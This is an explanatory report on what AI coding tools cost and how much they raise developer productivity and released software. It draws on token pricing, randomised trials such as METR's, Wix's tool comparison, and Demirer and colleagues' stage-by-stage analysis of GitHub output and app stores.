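Anthropic says in its prospectus that Opus 5.5 lowered customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which it attributes to cheaper tokens and fewer tokens per task. Cheaper tokens alone could account for much of the saving. Reading from the cache became 60% cheaper and everything else 20% cheaper, so a customer who had spent half the bill on cache reads would save 40% without using fewer tokens. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) finds that the saving holds at the default level of effort, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers, but that Opus 5.5 costs more than Opus 5 at the maximum level.

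Developers are giving agents longer jobs. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst says that businesses now run more agents, which carry out longer chains of steps, and that each task uses up more tokens for consumers too. In Baumann and colleagues' records, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. These sessions used about three times as many tokens per committed line as sessions in which developer and agent wrote the code together.

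Anthropic's averages fit this pattern. Its mid-priced Sonnet models cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in both 2025 and June 2026, while its estimate of daily spending more than doubled. Unless the old estimate was wrong, developers were using more tokens, more expensive models, or both. When the cost of a task falls 40%, a company saves money only if its developers give the tools fewer than about 1.7 times as many tasks as before.

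### Will tools cost more than developers?

The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecast in June that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Its announcement includes no salary figure or calculation, but it does list the assumptions: vendors will keep moving from per-seat fees to usage-based charges, light users will become regular ones, companies will let agents run without enough control, and vendors will raise model prices to pay for infrastructure and make a profit. Gartner sells companies advice on these matters, and the forecast comes with a list of recommended controls.

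The forecast can be tested with a hypothetical salary of $120,000, or $10,000 a month. The middle of Anthropic's range, $200 a month, is 2% of that, so the average bill would have to grow fiftyfold to match it. Anthropic's daily average rose about 2.2-fold in the nine months to April 2026, and at that pace the bill would pass the salary in early 2030. Its monthly average rose about 3.6-fold, which would put the date in mid-2028. Both calculations extrapolate years ahead from two data points, one of which may have been an underestimate. They still show that the fastest recent growth would have to continue for another two years for the forecast to hold.

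The assumption about charging for use has held up well so far, but the one about prices has not, given the price cuts in September and November. Landymore argues that vendors are still subsidising tokens to win customers, which would make later price increases likely. But Gergely, who examined the Bun rewrite, says that Anthropic sells tokens at a margin. Companies also react to large bills. Uber limits spending to 15% of the hypothetical salary, and would have to raise that limit almost sevenfold for its heaviest users to reach Gartner's threshold.

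A few teams already spend more on AI than on pay. Landymore mentions an Nvidia executive whose research team does so, and the makers of the game Spawn spend many times their payroll on AI. The gap between AI spending and pay is smaller in low-wage countries. Huxiu notes that $24,000 a year, the top of Uber's range, approaches a junior developer's salary in some places. A company could also choose to spend as much on AI as on pay if the agents did the work of several additional developers. But for the average developer in a rich country, the evidence up to December 2026 does not support the view that AI spending will exceed pay by 2028.

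### The cost of an accepted change

A monthly bill doesn't show what a company gets for its money. The cost of an accepted change does, and a simple formula gives it:

cost per accepted change = (tokens for all attempts + human time for all attempts) ÷ number of changes kept

Suppose a team starts 100 attempts. Each uses $2 of tokens, close to the 50-step job above, and 15 minutes of a developer's time to write the request, steer the agent and judge the result. At $100 an hour, that time costs $25. The team spends $200 on tokens and $2,500 on people. If it keeps 60 changes, each costs $45. If tokens were free, each would cost about $42. With tokens at the original price, keeping 80 changes instead of 60 would reduce the cost of each to about $34.

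The best evidence on how much agent-written code people keep comes from Baumann and colleagues. They used public projects whose developers had installed Entire, a tool that records each agent session and links it to the resulting commit. They replayed the agent's edits in sequence to identify the lines it wrote, then checked which of those lines were in the final commit. In the first data release, from April 2026, which covered about 6,000 sessions from 205 projects, 44.3% of agent-written lines survived, the figure that Bhati and others quote. In the September release, which covers almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, the share is 59.4%. The agents may have improved, but the mix of projects and tools also changed, so the two figures don't measure progress cleanly. Developers deleted about 30% of all agent-written lines before committing, which accounts for most of the loss.

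The method leaves out sessions in which the developer gives up and commits nothing, which makes agents look better than they are. It also counts an agent's code as lost when a developer rewrites it in another form, which makes agents look worse. The second problem seems small, since 92 of the 100 deleted pieces that the researchers checked by hand did not reappear in any form. The sample consists of early adopters working in public, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

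These are shares of lines, while the formula uses shares of changes. A developer may delete 40% of the lines in every draft and still accept every change. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) counted 12,256 pull requests by agents in projects using Java, of which 86.9% were merged. Nearly all came from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, and the count excludes attempts that never reached a pull request. For most teams, the true share probably lies between the line-based figures and this one. The table applies all three figures to the example, and adds a long unattended run that uses $27 of tokens and only five minutes of a developer's time.

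| Share kept | $2 of tokens, 15 minutes | Free tokens, 15 minutes | $27 of tokens, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.3% | $61 | $56 | $80 |
| 59.4% | $45 | $42 | $59 |
| 86.9% | $31 | $29 | $41 |

Tokens make up 7% of the cost in the first column and about three-quarters in the last. Token prices will therefore matter far more to companies that let agents run for hours than to those whose developers supervise short jobs.

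Baumann and colleagues also measured costs directly, for the roughly half of sessions they could match to a commit. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, the median token cost was $2.71 per 100 committed lines, and the median session time was 10.7 minutes. When developer and agent shared the writing, the medians were $0.92 and 5.5 minutes. At $100 an hour, the time is worth about $18 in the first case and $9 in the second, several times the token cost in both. The comparison is rough, because developers may do other things while an agent works and may choose different tasks for each way of working. It also leaves out time spent before and after the session, including a colleague's review.

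## How much faster do developers work with AI?

When developers supervise short agent jobs, the saving from AI depends mainly on how much of their time it frees. Since 2022, researchers have measured this by timing developers on particular tasks or by counting what each developer finishes in a week.

Time savings and output gains have to be converted to the same measure before they can be compared. If AI cuts the time per task by a fraction *t*, a developer can finish 1/(1 − *t*) times as many tasks in the same hours. A time saving of 50% therefore doubles output, while a 26% rise in output means about 21% less time on each task.

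### The Copilot trials

The best-known early experiment tested GitHub Copilot when it was only an autocomplete tool. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked recruited developers to write an HTTP server (a program that answers requests from web browsers) in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The group with Copilot finished in 55.8% less time than the group without it, or about 2.3 times as fast. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

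The task was easy for an AI tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the server was very basic, that the developers could see the tests it had to pass, and that the model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. They also list a trial by Paradis and colleagues at a large company, again with an invented task, in which AI made developers 21% faster.

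Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with Copilot during ordinary work, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), the developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The article also cites another paper by Cui and colleagues, in which weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

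*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that less experienced developers got most of the gain and took up the tool more readily. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who already knew their code had little or no measurable gain. Becker and colleagues also object to measuring output by the number of pull requests, because a developer with Copilot could split the same work into more of them.

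### The METR trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, designed their trial to avoid both weaknesses. They used real work and defined each task before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality rules. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

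Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. When it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Otherwise, the developer could use a search engine but no generative AI, including autocomplete. Developers usually recorded their screens and reported the time they had spent, including time on corrections that a reviewer asked for. The result therefore covers the developer's share of the work on an accepted change.

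The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differ by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.

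Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and both groups' predictions were further off than the developers'. The table applies all the figures to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
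|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and this probably contributed to the slowdown. They were free to work without the tools, so a developer who noticed that AI was slowing the work down could have stopped using it.

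To see where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 74 of the screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and did the work by hand.

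AI also slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well. It seemed to help with unfamiliar ones. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer commits code) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Much of what these developers knew about their projects was not written down, for example that an odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it. Becker and colleagues call their analysis of causes speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to test many explanations separately.

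Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. It is harder to rule out that developers did more on each task when they had AI. The developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, though chance could explain a difference of that size. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which developers may value but which does not reduce the hours an employer pays for.

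The trial is strong evidence that a developer can feel faster while working more slowly, but much weaker evidence about developers in general, since few people work on code they have known for five years. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and most of those who report the largest savings, such as Ford and Alderson, were building new things.

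### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones provided data on more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger. METR used the same method, choosing at random whether each task would be done with or without AI, but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

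The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group. At the $100 an hour used earlier, a two-hour task costs $200 of a developer's time without AI. With AI, that time costs $238 at the early-2025 estimate or $164 at the later estimate for returning developers, and tokens cost extra.

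METR thinks developers probably did gain more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because developers' enthusiasm for AI affected who took part in the experiment and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

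Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 27.5%, but if the developer keeps the three tasks with the 80% saving out of the experiment, the researchers measure 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. The bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, but the missing developers include the most active users of AI. The lower pay probably also made people less willing to work without AI. Other problems could have biased the result in either direction. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

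*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post using METR's data, looks for larger gains among the tasks in the experiment. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, but the speedup on even their most promising tasks was well below the savings that individual developers describe. The analysis doesn't cover tasks that developers never submitted to the experiment.

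### Wix's comparison of two tools

Companies can also compare their own staff. In December 2025 the website-building company Wix gave Claude Code to 21 volunteers, and over the next five weeks it added three more groups, for a total of 86 developers in four countries. In Wix Engineering's *Beyond Enthusiasm*, Boris Buliga measured how each participant's commits, pull requests and changed lines differed from the same person's figures for the previous 90 days. He then compared that change with the change over the same period among similar colleagues who used Cursor, a method called difference-in-differences.

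Buliga reports a large rise in output among Claude Code users, but only after they had learned to trust the tool and stopped watching it constantly. Cursor users' output barely changed, and a colleague who analysed the Cursor data separately found almost no link between how much people used the tool and how much they produced. Buliga found the same pattern when comparing the Claude Code group with only the 100 heaviest Cursor users in one department.

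The developers had the opposite impression. Cursor users said they had become much more productive, while Claude Code users thought they were producing only slightly more.

Nobody assigned the tools in this comparison at random, and people who volunteer for a new tool may be keener or have more suitable work waiting. Buliga had also been promoting Claude Code inside the company before he ran the test. Commits and pull requests have the flaw that Becker and colleagues described, and a developer's habits can change with the tool, for example if an agent records many small commits. The Wix result is good evidence that two AI tools can have very different effects on the same kind of developer, but poor evidence for the size of the gain in finished work.

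### A large trial without results so far

A trial in August 2026 could provide much better evidence on some of these questions. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of a large IT services firm in India to three groups, and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group had no AI, another had GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku (Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models), and the third had Copilot with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The firm switched off everyone's existing AI tools beforehand. The trial's registry entry lists no results yet.

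Participants worked in two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks. The tasks were to add features to an application whose code had never appeared online, so participants could not have seen it and the models could not have been trained on it. Hidden tests graded the work, and participants learned only how many they had passed. Because the time was fixed, the researchers compared how much correct work each group completed.

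Bennett and colleagues also gave participants formal specifications for the tasks in one block and interview transcripts in the other. In each interview, someone who didn't program described what they needed in everyday language. The researchers expect AI to help less with the tasks described in interviews. If they are right, AI would save less time on requests such as the invoice download than on a rewrite with a complete specification.

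The researchers removed every task that the strongest available model solved at the first attempt, so the trial leaves out the work on which AI saves the most time. They also put sales staff and others who don't normally code only in the two AI groups, and assume that these people would have scored zero without AI. For them, the trial can directly compare only the two AI groups.

### One model against another

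By late 2026 some researchers had stopped asking developers to work without AI and had begun comparing models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot of this approach by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, asked every participant to make the same script for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing AI model) run faster. The study randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

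The pilot has no group without AI, so it can't show how much faster either model makes a developer than working by hand. Multiplying the 1.8 by the time savings in METR's follow-up isn't safe either, because the people and the work were different. The task also suits agents unusually well, because an agent can measure a script's running time after every attempt, much as the agents that rewrote Bun could run its tests.

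In the same month, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reached the less favorable conclusion in its title, using data on ordinary projects. No customer could use Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July 2026 because of a US export-control directive. The study compares the share of Fable 5 users' pull requests that projects accepted before, during and after the interruption with the share for developers who had never used the model. It also compares the pull requests that developers merged in the week before and the week after each of eight upgrades to the Opus and Sonnet models.

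The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a developer who reaches the same result in half the time may still have the same share of pull requests accepted. The developers also chose when to upgrade, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the work they had planned for that week.

### Self-reports, new kinds of task and parallel agents

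Developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them are easy to collect, but they err in both directions. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that participants in Peng and colleagues' study guessed that Copilot had made them about 35% more productive, which was less than the measured effect. At Wix, one group guessed too high and the other too low. No fixed correction would therefore convert perceived speedups into real ones. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the gain.

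Developers also do different things once they have an agent. At Wix, 47% of those who answered the final survey had accomplished something they would not have tried before. METR distinguishes between the speedup on the tasks people used to do, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work, and shows that these can differ widely. Searls, for example, built a small tool in about three hours instead of weeks. If it would have taken two working weeks, or 80 hours, by hand, the speedup on that task was about 27 times. But he would never have spent 80 hours on it. If the tool was worth, say, one day's work to him, he got eight hours' worth of value from three hours of work, or about 2.7 times as much.

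Estimates worked out from other records have the same difficulty. In METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether they could be used to estimate how much time agents save, and treated the result as an upper bound. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, he concludes that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. This is far less than the eightfold increase in code, and it assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

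Running agents in parallel makes even the timing of tasks unreliable. Suppose a developer starts three agents at once, each on a task that would take 50 minutes by hand. Each agent takes an hour, and each task requires 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A developer who records the time from start to finish would log 60 minutes per task and appear 20% slower than without AI, even though all three tasks were done in one hour instead of two and a half. Some developers in METR's follow-up reported this kind of problem because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running.

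Counting only active human time, as in the pilot, avoids the error, but developers must then keep track of their attention as they switch between agents. METR has also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would make it harder to withhold particular tasks. However, it expects even more developers would refuse to take part, and it would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size.

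## Does more code lead to more released software?

Code that a developer finishes sooner still has to pass review and go out in a release before it reaches users. To find out how much of the extra code gets that far, Demirer and colleagues counted what more than 100,000 GitHub developers produced at each stage, before and after the developers adopted an AI tool.

### Matching each developer with a similar one

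The researchers combined GitHub's public records of commits, pull requests and releases with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot and when. Other companies' tools leave traces in the code. For example, Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, so a developer's first change to such a file indicates when they adopted the tool.

They then paired each adopter with a developer who showed no sign of using any of the tools, had opened a pull request on the same date or in the same week one year earlier, and had made about as many commits in the 11 weeks before it. The one-year gap avoids comparing adopters with people who were already using AI without leaving a public trace. Matching on a pull request matters because developers often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, when their output would have risen anyway. Comparing them with idle developers would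 overstate the tool's effect.

Like Wix, the researchers used difference-in-differences and compared each person's weekly output with that person's earlier average. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, to exclude an early burst of experimenting.

The results are averages of individual percentage changes, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a prolific one. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only about 11%.

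### The fall-off from stage to stage

The table shows output as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

| Stage | Agents that work alongside the developer | All three generations of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.2 | 1.3 |

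Developers who adopted agents that work alongside them changed 741% more lines of code, but their projects put out only 20% more releases. For autocomplete, the increases were 228% and 10%.

The last column adds up separate estimates for the three generations, since the researchers did not follow one group of people through all of them. Its figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents because the researchers could not isolate the agents' contribution.

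A 30% rise in releases is still worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer costs $10,000 a month and the tools cost $200. If the developer works the same hours and each release is worth as much as before, the cost per release falls by about 22%. With 20% more releases, it falls by 15%. Both reductions are far smaller than the 90% Alderson estimates for small projects. However, the GitHub records don't include working hours, and some of the extra output may come from people who spent more time coding because they enjoyed the new tools.

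Results also differ between tools. Adopters of Claude Code had 29% more releases, compared with 1% more for Copilot's agent mode and no increase for Codex, excluding the work Codex did on its own. Demirer and colleagues warn that Claude Code, which developers mostly run from a command line, may attract more skilled people, who would benefit more from any tool.

The gains were largest among the least active developers. Those in the bottom quarter, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, made 217% more commits after adopting agents, compared with 62% more in the top quarter. The tenth of developers who had changed the most lines of code before adoption changed 3% fewer afterward, and the tenth who had made the most releases showed no gain in releases. Total output therefore probably grew by less than the averages suggest, because the most active developers produce a large part of it.

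### Would these developers have produced more anyway?

The researchers tested whether busy periods explain the results by applying the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro was a paid plan with extra features for collaboration. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and its adopters leave a configuration file in the project, much as Claude Code's users do. Both tools produced a burst of activity that soon faded. By weeks 21 to 30, GitHub Pro had no clear effect on commits, while Docker's adopters made 23% more commits. Even if that entire 23% were bias, the 109% gain in commits from agents would fall only to about 86%.

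This check gives less support to the results for the other stages. Docker's adopters also changed 183% more lines of code, and their projects had 12% more releases. Subtracting that 12% in the same way would leave only 8% more releases for agents that work alongside developers, and no increase for autocomplete. This probably subtracts too much, since Docker may itself help people release software, but the evidence for any increase in releases is still much weaker than the evidence for more commits.

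Other checks support the main result. Adopters and their counterparts followed similar trends before adoption. The gains from agents lasted at least 30 weeks, while those from the other tools faded within about five. The estimated 36% increase in commits from autocomplete is fairly close to the 26% increase in tasks completed in the randomised trials by Cui and colleagues, which Demirer and Musolff helped run.

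### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play for Android phones, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. They used repeated snapshots of the first three because a single list of current apps would miss many older ones that the stores had removed.

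New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, although that growth began before agents became common. New Google Play apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge showed no acceleration.

Figures from the app tracker Sensor Tower show the same boom at Apple. The Information reports that 235,800 new apps appeared in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The total for the first half of the year was about 560,000, double the year before, according to The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. That implies about 324,000 new apps in the second quarter. App Store releases were already rising when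 Mike Judge asked in September 2025 where the flood of cheap software was, and they surged within a year. The annual total will probably still look less unusual than the growth rate, because the store also received about 890,000 new apps in 2016.

App Store downloads grew by only 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. Demirer and colleagues measured the use of new apps more directly, by adding up the installations that each month's new Android apps and Chrome extensions received in their first three months. For iPhone apps they counted ratings instead, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. The totals for iPhone and Android apps were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, while those for Chrome extensions continued to fall.

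People could still benefit from new software without total use rising, by switching to apps that suited them better. The researchers reject this explanation because the share of new apps that hardly anyone uses went up. On the iPhone, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

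The number of apps that find an audience can grow even as their share falls. The proportion of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. If the 14% also held in the first quarter of 2026, when 84% more apps appeared, about 23% more apps found at least a small audience than a year earlier. But the flat totals show that these extra audiences were small. An app written for a few friends would also count as a failure here, even if it did exactly what they wanted.

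The Star describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a phone app before. He spent about seven weeks making a news reader with the help of AI, and it brought 1,300 downloads and about $500 in profit. His next app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and brought 20,000 downloads and about $3,000. The second app brought in more money for less work, but a full week at the $100 an hour used earlier would cost $4,000.

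The extra apps also create work for Apple, whose staff review each one by hand before it appears. In 2026 developers complained of longer waits, in one case about a month. Apple replied that the app in that case had needed extra technical review and that the company processes 90% of submissions within 48 hours.

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why use stayed flat, but their data cannot distinguish between them. The extra apps may be worse, because testing, polishing and adapting a product to its users still take human effort. Or they may be as good as earlier apps, but people have limited time and the stores can recommend only so many apps, so even excellent new software would mostly compete for the same attention. Both explanations could be true. A year is also a short time for a new app to find its users.

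*App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that worldwide revenue from apps other than games grew by 14.6% in the second quarter of 2026, to $24.4 billion, while revenue from games fell by 4.5%. Most of the growth came from generative AI apps, so the figures are weak evidence that cheaper coding had created new demand for apps in general.

### Why the gains shrink

To explain the fall-off, Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with further effort. Turning commits into a pull request, for example, takes commits and also somebody's time to check that they belong together. They write this as

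*y* = [*a* × *x*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *h*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *y* is the output of a stage, *x* is the output of the previous stage, *h* is the effort at this stage and *a* is the weight on *x*. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily *x* and *h* can replace each other. When *σ* is near zero, they are needed in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, and a surplus of either is useless. When *σ* is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

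Now suppose that AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* while the effort at this stage stays the same. This stage's output then grows by the factor

*G* = [*w* × *A*^*r* + (1 − *w*)]^(1/*r*)

The weight *w* measures how much this stage initially depends on the previous one. If *w* is 0.5, 1% more input from the previous stage raises this stage's output by about 0.5%.

For example, with a single stage and equal weights, *w* is 0.5, and the researchers' estimated elasticity of 0.25 makes *r* equal to −3. If developers at the online shop produce 2.8 times as many commits, and the people who turn commits into releases work the same hours, the expression in brackets is 0.5/22 + 0.5, or about 0.523, since 2.8 cubed is about 22. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.24, so the shop gets 24% more finished output. If the number of commits grew without limit, the first term would vanish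 and the result would be 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, which is only about two percentage points more.

The table repeats the example with higher elasticities.

| Elasticity | 2.8 times the input | 10 times the input | Unlimited input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.60 | 2.55 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.16 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, so an elasticity of 0.25 is more pessimistic than the earlier calculation of what free code could save. The main reason is that the model keeps the effort at each later stage fixed, while Amdahl's law assumes a company can shift the effort it saves on writing code to everything else. In practice, a developer who writes less code can review more of it, and Demirer and colleagues call their fixed-effort assumption a significant simplification.

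In the model, an agent's work at each stage counts only up to the amount that people have time to review. If a reviewer can check five changes a day, an agent that writes 20 still contributes five. Better agents would raise the number the reviewer can check, and an agent whose work needed no review would remove the limit.

### Where the 0.25 comes from

The researchers estimated the elasticity from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later stage must have come through the earlier ones. They started with its 228% effect on lines of code and looked for the elasticity and weight that best matched the measured gains at the five later stages. The best fit was an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75, which is higher than the weight in the example above. The table shows the results of applying the formula stage by stage with these values.

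| Stage | Gain from the formula | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The fit is good, but two adjustable numbers can fit five data points even if the theory is wrong. With the same settings, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%, because part of the gain is lost at each stage.

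Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%. This effect, like their effects on files, commits and pull requests, was well above what the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents help directly at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised the number of pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. Their gain comes later in the process, with fewer stages left before release, so a small improvement in reviewing or releasing software could increase releases more than a large improvement in writing it.

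The computer scientist Murat Demirbas, reviewing the paper by Demirer and colleagues on his blog, doubts that software moves along a neat production line, since a single commit often changes dozens of files. He still accepts the main point and restates it with Amdahl's law. He compares the speedups in commits and releases and finds that each generation of tools behaves as if it could accelerate only about 35% of the work. However good the tools became, that would limit released software to about 1.5 times the amount without them.

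The 35% is close to the share of time developers spend writing code, which Demirbas takes as a sign that it is sensible. But the figure depends on his choice to start from commits. The same calculation with lines of code gives 13% for autocomplete, 19% for agents that work alongside developers and 24% for all three generations. On that measure, the share has grown with each generation, so the cap may not be fixed.

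### Weaknesses in the evidence

The fall from 17.3 times for lines of code to 1.3 times for releases is so steep partly because lines of code are a poor measure of work. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, and Demirer and colleagues accept that this may inflate the number of lines and files. Commits are a fairer starting point, and the fall from 2.8 times for commits to 1.3 times for releases is much smaller but still large. Developers could in theory have raised the number of commits by splitting the same work into more of them, but the average commit did not get shorter.

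The study also gives every release the same weight, whether it contains one small repair or a year of work. If AI lets a team put more into each release, the count does not include that gain. Many web services deploy changes continuously without publishing formal releases on GitHub.

The method of counting releases has two further problems. For each week, it counts how many of the projects a developer worked on in the past 12 weeks published a release. Someone who contributes to more projects therefore scores higher even if each project releases as often as before. Adopters of agents did work on about 26% more projects, which could account for much of the 20% gain. On the other hand, the method includes only people with a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which for Claude Code means about 2,800 of 17,300 adopters. It therefore leaves out people who published their first program because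 of AI, the kind of new software Ford and Alderson expect.

The activity data also come only from public projects. Microsoft's internal records for November 2025 show that public traces reveal about 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, and the rest used it only in private projects. The identified users did 73% of their agent work in public, so the study describes them fairly well, but it is less informative about company developers whose work is entirely private. Evidence on the internal tools that Alderson describes has to come from companies, as in a Harvard study of firms.

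As at Wix, people chose to adopt the tools, and the matching can only account for differences that show up in past activity. The study also does not measure quality directly. Ratings and downloads give some indication of it, but they do not show whether the extra releases have more faults or are more useful.

The elasticity may also rise. The estimate of 0.25 describes autocomplete in 2022, when people did all the reviewing and releasing. If AI takes over more of that work, extra code will no longer have to wait for people, and a single estimate for the whole chain would be higher. The second table shows that at an elasticity of 0.75, the ceiling in the example is 8 times instead of 1.26 times. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. Kwa's estimate that agents more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic is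 already well above the researchers' 30%.

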